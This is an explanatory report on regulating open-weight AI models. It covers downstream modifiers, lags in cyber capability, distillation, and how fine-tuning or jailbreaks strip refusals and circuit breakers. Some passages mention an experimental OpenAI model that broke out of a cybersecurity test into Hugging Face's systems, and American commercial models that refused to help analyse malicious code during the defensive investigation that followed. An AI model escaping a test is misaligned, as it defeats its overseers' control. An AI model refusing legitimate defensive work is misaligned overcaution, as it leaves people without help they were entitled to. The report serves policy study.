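# Open-weight AI models, downstream modifiers and the limits of supervising a few developers

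## Open weights, downstream modifiers and the case for supervising a few developers

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through services the developer controls. This matters for regulation because most of the safety rules that governments have written for the most capable models bind the company that trained them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act mainly covers models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act mainly covers those above 10^26. Few organisations train anything that large. Supervising them works well when the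 company that trained a model also decides who may use it and how. Once the company publishes the weights, thousands of people it doesn't know can hold and change the model, and it is much less clear that supervising the company still addresses the danger.

### What weights are and what it means to publish them

A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations that turns a piece of text into a probability for every word that could come next. The weights are the fixed numbers in those calculations. A single layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and applies a simple function f to the result, to give f(Wx). A large model stacks many such layers and has billions of weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, over trillions of words of text, so that the model predicts the text well. Training is the expensive part of making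 a model, and the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes is the model's training compute.

Training produces a file containing the model's weights. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills about 54 gigabytes, which takes roughly an hour to download on a fast home connection. The software for running such files is free, so someone who has the file has the whole working model and needs nothing further from the company that made it.

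Open-weight models are not quite open source, though people often call them that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. So a person can change how a model behaves without knowing much about how it came to behave that way. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives this partial knowledge as one reason why people who modify models may overlook the risks they create.

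People can alter a published model in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, usually far fewer than the original training used. An adapter does a similar job but stores the change as a small add-on, leaving the original file unchanged. Merging combines the weights of two or more models. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer digits, which shrinks the 54-gigabyte model above to about 14 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a good graphics card. People quantize a model to make it cheaper to run, and usually don't intend to change its behaviour.

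### Who stands between the developer and the user

The original developer trains the model. If it publishes the weights, it normally uploads them to a model hub, a website where others can find and download model files. Hugging Face runs the largest hub, and Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, runs its own, ModelScope. A hosting service runs the model on its own machines and sells access to customers who lack the hardware. A downstream modifier fine-tunes or otherwise changes the model, then keeps the result private, sells it as a product or uploads it to a hub. The user may get the model from any of these parties, and one organisation can fill several of the roles. Williams and colleagues call modifiers "downstream developers", and also use the term for people who build software around the model without changing its weights, for example to let it use tools.

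Closed models have many modifiers too. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify OpenAI's models, grew from just over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year, according to figures cited by Williams and colleagues. But those customers never receive the weights, and the service's operator can inspect their training data, refuse a job or switch off the modified model. Supervising the developer is therefore compatible with large numbers of modifiers, provided they all have to use a service run by the developer or its business partner.

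Open weights let people other than the original developer modify and redistribute a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examines Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and finds a new layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Among models created in the last year of that period, the largest share of downloads (16.4%) went to lmstudio-community, an account that republishes models in formats suited to home computers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trains its own models, had 9.6%.

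Modifiers also build on each other's work. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models. One IBM language model, Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and thirteen of those were quantizations. The other 128 descend from two fine-tunes, so they may have inherited whatever those two changed or broke. Laufer and colleagues also found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent to child, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms, and that documentation gets shorter. A developer's warnings and conditions are therefore likely to weaken over a few generations, even if nobody tries to remove them.

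### What the developer can no longer do

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the safety measures that depend on controlling access to a model. Publishing the model's weights affects these measures as follows.

| What the developer of a closed model can do | What remains once the weights are public |
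|---|---|
| Monitor use for signs of misuse | Nothing, for copies on other people's machines |
| Filter dangerous requests and answers | Nothing on those copies, unless whoever runs them adds filters |
| Ban an account | Nothing: a person with a copy needs no account |
| Patch a weakness in the safeguards | The developer can publish a better version, but the old one still works |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can take down its own page, but not the copies |
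| Train the model to refuse harmful requests | The training stays in the weights until someone reverses it |

The developer can keep all these measures on the version it runs itself. But someone who wants to avoid them only has to use another copy, and nobody can recall a file once it has been downloaded.

That permanence is also much of why people value open weights. AISI notes that an organisation can run such a model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Developer control also has drawbacks, as Hugging Face found in the summer of 2026 after an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into its systems. Hugging Face wanted to use American commercial models to investigate, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. According to Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's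 approach to AI safety*, it turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead.

Some developers give up technical control over how their models are used but try to keep contractual control through an acceptable use policy that forbids certain uses. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found such a policy in the documentation of only 106. They argue that even a legally binding policy may achieve little, because developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to detect a breach.

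### How many modifiers there are

Nobody has counted downstream modifiers, so the available figures are for models, mostly on Hugging Face. Williams and colleagues put the number of modifiers "in the thousands" when Hugging Face reportedly held over 900,000 models. The hub has since more than tripled in size. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of Hugging Face's summer 2026 report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, puts the number of public models at 2.43 million at the start of the year and 2.96 million seven months later, an increase of about 2,500 a day. The total had passed 3 million by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), which covers the company's autumn report.

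Not all of these are modifications of other models, but the number of derivatives of a single family shows the scale. Hugging Face's summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appearing every day. 凤凰网 reports that Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives by the end of November, which is consistent with that rate.

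Other counts of Qwen derivatives are higher. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were more than 300,000. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compared Alibaba's number with Hugging Face's and noted that the hub's download figures exclude private deployments and models obtained elsewhere. The count depends heavily on how a derivative is defined, and the narrow count on one hub is best read as a lower bound.

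It is a lower bound on the number of models, though, and the number of people behind them could be much smaller. Nvidia and AMD each published over 200 new model repositories in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. Some uploads barely involve a person. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026 about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, including datasets and applications as well as models, came from software that identified itself as an AI agent. Meanwhile, people who modify a model for private use need not upload it, and those who remove safeguards to commit a crime have good reason not to, so these figures probably miss the modifiers a regulator would most like to find.

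Most uploaded models are rarely downloaded. In the summer report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. (The spring report put the share below 200 at about half, so the two reports may not count downloads in the same way.) A regulator that watched only the most popular 1.5% of the 2.96 million repositories would still have some 44,000 to cover. Downloads are also a poor measure of danger, since a model altered for a crime can do harm with only one user.

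The modifiers have little in common. Williams and colleagues mention individuals, academic researchers, start-ups and multinationals, as well as people who mean harm. Hugging Face reports that independent developers accounted for 17% of downloads on its platform before 2022 and 39% in 2025. Large American companies also modify models. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. Some were fine-tuned, and others were only quantized or converted for particular chips. A rule for modifiers would have to work for both a chip manufacturer and a student with a rented graphics card.

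### The case for supervising a few developers

No regulator could examine tens of thousands of modifiers the way a bank supervisor examines a bank. Supervising only the companies that train the most capable models avoids that problem, and the case for it is serious. Frontier training takes money and hardware that few organisations have, so the group stays small without any effort by the regulator. These companies know their models better than anyone else and can pay for testing and security. Williams and colleagues, whose main concern is the risk from modifiers, still call these developers a sensible place to start, because they have the resources to take effective measures.

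A small group is also easier for a small regulator to supervise. Its staff can learn how each company tests its models, read the safety reports closely and notice when this year's answers contradict last year's. If a model is closed, the regulator can change what every user gets by instructing one company. This approach also leaves modifiers alone, most of whom do harmless or useful work. Some adapt models to fields such as medicine and finance that the original developer does not know well, and others find and fix safety problems.

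These are good reasons to begin with the large developers. But supervising them is enough only if the danger stays within the supervisory perimeter, meaning the set of actors and activities on which a regulator can impose duties and check compliance. The argument that it does rests on five premises, and open release puts each of them in doubt.

1. Only a few developers hold dangerous capability. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones after a lag, which AISI puts at four to seven months for cyber skills, and from then on anyone with suitable hardware can have the same capability.
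2. Their safeguards stay on the model. A person who holds the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and can train away its refusals.
3. Modifiers who add serious risk become supervised themselves. The EU decides whether a modifier counts as a provider, the party that bears the legal duties, largely by how much computation the modification took, and a cheap modification can still be a dangerous one.
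4. The original developer's duties cover all other modifications. The developer would have to foresee, before release, what strangers will do to its model, because afterwards it can neither see their changes nor undo them.
5. The regulator can reach the original developer and its model. The developer may be in another country, and even one that obeys every order cannot retrieve the copies that other people have made.

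## How far open-weight models trail the most capable closed ones

The first premise is that only a few developers hold dangerous capabilities. For any particular capability, this stops being true once an open-weight model acquires it. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

### How to measure the lag

Researchers measure the lag by giving open and closed models the same test. If an open-weight model released on day t scores x, and the first closed model to score at least x did so on day u, the lag is t − u days.

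*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days, using a general index of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. The lag of the best open-weight model grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better one, so it is smallest when the model is released.

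The measured lag also depends on the test. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, plotted the lag on a headline index from Artificial Analysis and found that it had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin then did the same for 18 separate benchmarks, and the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka's measurement on a related index still showed a three-month lag.

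Old tests can also hide the lag. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that it is a mistake to compare models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks. A test on which open and closed models both get nearly everything right shows no lag, even if one kind is far better at harder work.

### What AISI found in July 2026

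A test of a dangerous skill is more useful than a general index to a regulator worried about danger. AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail in this skill. It chose DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), each of which was arguably the leading open-weight model when it came out.

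One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with ten years or more in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. Both had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

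The other part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack alone. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack path that it estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the most capable models at cyber tasks even when it was new.

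AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on these results. Its earlier internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had given a lag of six to ten months. The new range fits GLM-5.2 well, but DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the simulated network implies a lag of more than seven months, so the shorter estimate depends a good deal on GLM-5.2.

The study also compares prices, which affect how many people could use the capability. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so actual costs may differ. Still, someone who can't afford specialised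 chips can rent time on them for a few dollars.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has fewer such networks to test on. AISI also cautions that a model that stalls may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may lose track during a long task, and the results don't distinguish the two. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

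In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had ever seen. The study's most important caveat is that it matched open-weight models to closed ones from before those jumps. AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

### Why Kimi K3 looked much further behind

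The next test seemed to show a much wider gap. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the company released the weights. They found that it performed "significantly below" the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to write a program that uses it to attack the software. The score depends on how far the attack gets, from crashing the software to running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the final stage on an average of 20 of the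 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never reached it.

Kimi K3 also attempted AISI's 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, whereas the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison is with versions that ordinary customers could not use.

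The two findings are compatible because one is a gap in time and the other is a gap in score. Suppose closed models gain 2 points a month on some test and an open-weight model stays exactly five months behind. The gap in score is 10 points. If closed models then gain 20 points in a single month, the gap grows to 28 points, though the open-weight model is still five months behind. Closed models made a leap of this kind in April 2026. AISI's study identified which older closed models the open-weight ones resembled, while the joint assessment compared Kimi K3 with the newest closed models, which came after the leap.

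The gap also depends on the kind of task. The security company Irregular tested Kimi K3 on long attack scenarios that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now solved some too. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with staying reliable over a long operation and recovering from setbacks.

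A model's unreliability protects people less when an attacker can run it repeatedly. If a model succeeds in one run out of ten and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 90% at 22 runs. At a few dollars a run, an attacker can afford that. However, failed attempts on a real network might alert somebody, and a success rate estimated from one success in ten runs is rough.

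### Whether open-weight models repeated the April jump

An answer to AISI's open question came within weeks, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

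Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help. It produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits commercially if people think open release is dangerous, but other testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

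Some evidence points to a wider gap. AsiaOne also reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That is the best result the company has recorded for an open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar test. CAISI's parent agency put GLM-5.3's cyber lag at around four months. The research organisation Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, using its own index of cyber tests (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

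CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in general ability, based on tests of cyber skill, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) estimated that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in cyber skill.

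| Open-weight model | What the test covered | Lag at release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | General ability | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber skill | about 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | about 6 months | CAISI |
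| GLM-5.3 | Cyber skill | about 4 months | AsiaOne, citing CAISI's parent agency |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber skill | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3 | General ability | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days | Raschka |

These estimates range from two months to eight. They differ partly because of who did the testing, since CAISI estimates much longer general lags than Raschka does. But the models also have different strengths. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were closer to the frontier in cyber skill than in general ability, while Kimi K3 was only three months behind on a general index but did poorly at writing exploits. A regulator therefore can't infer a model's lag in a dangerous skill from its overall ranking.

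A serious limitation of these evaluations is that none gives a lag for biology, the other field in which governments most fear misuse. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. The science questions in a general benchmark are a poor substitute, because answering them is very different from helping someone make a pathogen. The lag in biology may also be four to seven months, but there isn't enough evidence here to assume so.

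### Who publishes capable weights

The leading open-weight developers are mostly Chinese: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. They place fairly high in general rankings. According to Mozilla, the top four models on Artificial Analysis's main index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. The French company Mistral is the main publisher of capable weights in Europe.

American companies publish weights too, though usually not those of their best models. OpenAI released two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Google has an open family alongside its closed Gemini models. The strongest American open-weight model in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. Raschka places it 175 days behind the most capable closed models at its release, and about three months behind the leading Chinese model.

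Meta once held that position. Its Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier when Meta released it in 2024. But Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. That leaves the company free to decide model by model.

This makes nine organisations. A regulator that already supervised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon would have to add about five more, four of them in China. The part of the premise about developers is therefore fairly sound, since a small regulator could keep track of ten. The premise is weaker in saying that these developers "hold" the capability, because each release passes it to anyone who downloads the model.

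### How distillation shortens the lag

Open-weight developers can catch up with closed models partly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model a large number of prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model to make those answers more probable when given the same prompts. It pays for access and a comparatively small amount of training, without having to repeat the research and failed experiments that the stronger model's developer has already paid for.

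Companies often use the technique to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about using a competitor's model without permission. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs of Anthropic's Fable. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that, according to TNW, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee, in a joint investigation with the House select committee on China, cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs.

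Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had already responded to the general charge in talks in July by defending distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap is narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

An April 2026 White House memorandum said that distilled models only appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true until a few months earlier but is no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's cyber skill as a counterexample.

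Kimi K3 fits the White House's description better. The Decoder suggests that its weakness at exploits may be a sign of distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of general knowledge and programming but few exploits, and a model trained on them would have the same gap. If this is right, a closed model's safeguards also keep the most dangerous skills out of a rival's copy.

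This protection seems limited, judging by GLM-5.3. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company expanded its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what works, and built synthetic environments for the model to practise in. This method suits hacking because a computer can check whether an exploit works, so no stronger model has to demonstrate one. Distillation may have supplied some of the underlying ability, but a developer with a good base model can apparently train the dangerous skill on its own.

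### What a supervisor can do with a few months

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. When a closed model first shows a dangerous skill, a regulator can expect a downloadable model with a similar skill before long, and can warn the people who would have to deal with it.

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3's weights were public within five months. Defenders had a useful head start, although finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the software's owner fixes it and they install the fix. The same head start would help much less against a biological threat, because developing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes far longer than patching software.

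The warning could begin earlier than the published lags imply. Those lags start from a closed model's public release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A regulator that receives developers' internal test results would learn of a new danger sooner than one that waits for a product launch. This is an advantage of supervising the frontier companies, though it does not stop the capability from spreading.

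An open-weight developer can add a little to this lag by delaying release. Z.ai used its delay to have vetted security partners evaluate the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But Z.ai chose the length of the delay itself and ended it early.

The lag may not stay at its present length. Mozilla compares models by the length of task, in hours of human work, that they can complete half the time. It estimates that open models lag by 4.4 months, and that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though Dborin's line to zero is a reason to distrust such extrapolations. The House Homeland Security Committee says that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lead in cyber security. Barry's estimate of six to seven months suggests that this is too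 strong, but CAISI's estimate of four months supports it.

The lag could also grow. Closed developers might keep their best models to themselves or get better at detecting distillation, and the committee reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A regulator that plans around a fixed number of months could misjudge the lag in either direction, and may get little notice from developers. Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months, and reports in its model card that cyber skill grew faster than it had expected.

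## What fine-tuning can change, and which safeguards survive it

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same on whatever scale they can afford. This challenges the second premise, that a developer's safeguards stay on the model. Some modifiers remove the safeguards on purpose, and others weaken them by accident while training the model for something harmless. Further training can also make a model better at a dangerous task, which is a separate problem because even a model that refuses nothing is limited by its abilities.

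*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that filters outside the model don't survive release, because anyone who has the weights can switch them off. The main safeguard inside the weights is refusal training. The developer gives the model dangerous requests and adjusts the weights until a refusal is the most probable reply. This changes little of what the model learned earlier, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still contain the chemistry. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. More fine-tuning can quickly restore the hidden abilities.

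### Removing safeguards on purpose

Removing a model's refusals costs very little compared with training it. Williams and colleagues cite researchers who did this cheaply while largely preserving the model's capabilities. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI removed refusals from its own gpt-oss model. The altered version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its score on graduate-level science questions. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, one of the most capable open-weight models.

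Only one person has to remove a model's safeguards, because once they upload the altered model, anyone else can download it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of public text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Not everyone who does this means harm. Perplexity, an AI search company, published an "uncensored" version of DeepSeek's R1 model under its own name.

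There is much less evidence about the harm that results. The clearest evidence concerns images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In August 2025 Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm by modifiers "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that this is because harm is hard to trace to a particular modification and journalists rarely ask whether a misused model had been altered. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that more harm has occurred. All of this evidence predates open-weight models that can build working exploits on their own.

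Fine-tuning can also undo the safeguards of closed models. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service until it acted on harmful instructions. But OpenAI still held the altered model and could switch it off.

### Losing safeguards by accident

A modifier can also lose the safeguards unintentionally. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets made models less safe. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to fit the new examples, and if none of them involves a dangerous request, nothing in the training preserves the model's tendency to refuse such requests.

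O'Brien and colleagues saw this happen to circuit breaking, a stronger safeguard than ordinary refusal training. Circuit breaking trains a model so that dangerous topics disrupt its internal processing. When the researchers trained a circuit-broken model further on Wikipedia articles, the protection quickly stopped working, and the model answered questions that circuit breaking had kept it from answering.

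Modifiers who do no fine-tuning may have the same problem. Casper and colleagues list merging and quantization among the changes that can impair a model's safety, though they don't estimate how often this happens. Quantized copies are among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, so many people may be running versions whose refusals nobody has checked. The usual checks don't test refusals. When CAISI evaluated a quantized GLM-5.2, it confirmed that the model matched the developer's scores in science and mathematics, but matching those scores would not reveal weaker refusals.

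Regulators can address accidental loss of safeguards more easily than deliberate removal. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service doesn't want to make it dangerous and would probably run a standard safety test afterwards if given one, whereas a criminal would not.

### Models released with weak safeguards

The second premise also assumes that the original model has good safeguards to begin with. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, evaluated GLM-5.2 in 2026 on offensive cyber tasks and on dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in capability, and it refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

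CAISI's results were more mixed. It gave GLM-5.2 thirty plainly malicious cyber requests, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals). CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step, without stating any malicious purpose, and the model refused none. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

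These results are compatible with SaferAI's if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to how a request is worded. Such refusals would stop a careless attacker but do little against one who leaves out the reason for asking. CAISI also treats its results as a lower bound on misuse, because it tested only prompting and left the model's refusals in place.

GLM-5.3 seems no better protected. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. So an attacker might not need to spend the $1,200. Some closed models have similar weaknesses. The Next Web reports that researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit, found hundreds of jailbreaks that work on almost any request to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or xAI's Grok 4.5. But the developers can still patch those models for every user.

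Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing its weights. On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues had to train it to stop refusing before they could measure how well it could answer.

### How much capability a cheap change can add

Fine-tuning can also make a model more capable, as can changes to the software around it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published techniques of both kinds in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. These include giving a model tools such as a web browser, writing better prompts, adding software that organises a long task into steps, picking the best of several answers, and generating better data for further training.

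Because these techniques help with different tasks, Davidson and colleagues converted the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with C operations scores s on a benchmark, and an enhancement raises the score to s′. If an unenhanced model would need C′ training operations to score s′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used for the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a gain of 5 is equivalent to another 4 × 10^25 operations of training, while a fine-tune at 1% takes 10^23, or one four-hundredth as many. At 1%, the fine-tune is also far below the one-third threshold at which the modifier would count as a provider under the EU's indicator.

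Each of these gains applies to a particular benchmark. A fivefold gain from browsing and another from better prompts may not combine into a 25-fold gain, and neither necessarily helps with a dangerous task. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. Some of the techniques, such as prompting, don't change the weights, so customers of closed models can use them too.

The review dates from December 2023, and developers now do much of this work before release. OpenAI had put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, so Wallace and colleagues did not expect more training to change its general abilities dramatically. The results of their attempts to improve its hacking matched this expectation. A modifier who starts from such a model may have less to gain than one who started from a typical 2023 model.

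Z.ai's fine-tuning of GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 is newer evidence that large gains are still possible. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it raised the model's score on Artificial Analysis's general index by seven points. Anthropic tested whether the models could take full control of a running program, using 100 tasks drawn from open-source software. Vonk reports that GLM-5.2 succeeded at none of them, GLM-5.3 at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%.

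Neither result is a compute-equivalent gain, so they can't be compared directly with the 2023 figures. Z.ai also knows its own model better than an outsider would, and has more computing power than most modifiers. GLM-5.3 therefore indicates what a well-funded modifier could do to a strong open-weight model, but it is a poor guide to what a student could do.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

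If other people can change a model after release, testing only the released version underestimates the danger. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI wanted to know whether a hostile actor could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyber, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model with High capability in biology could give inexperienced people meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

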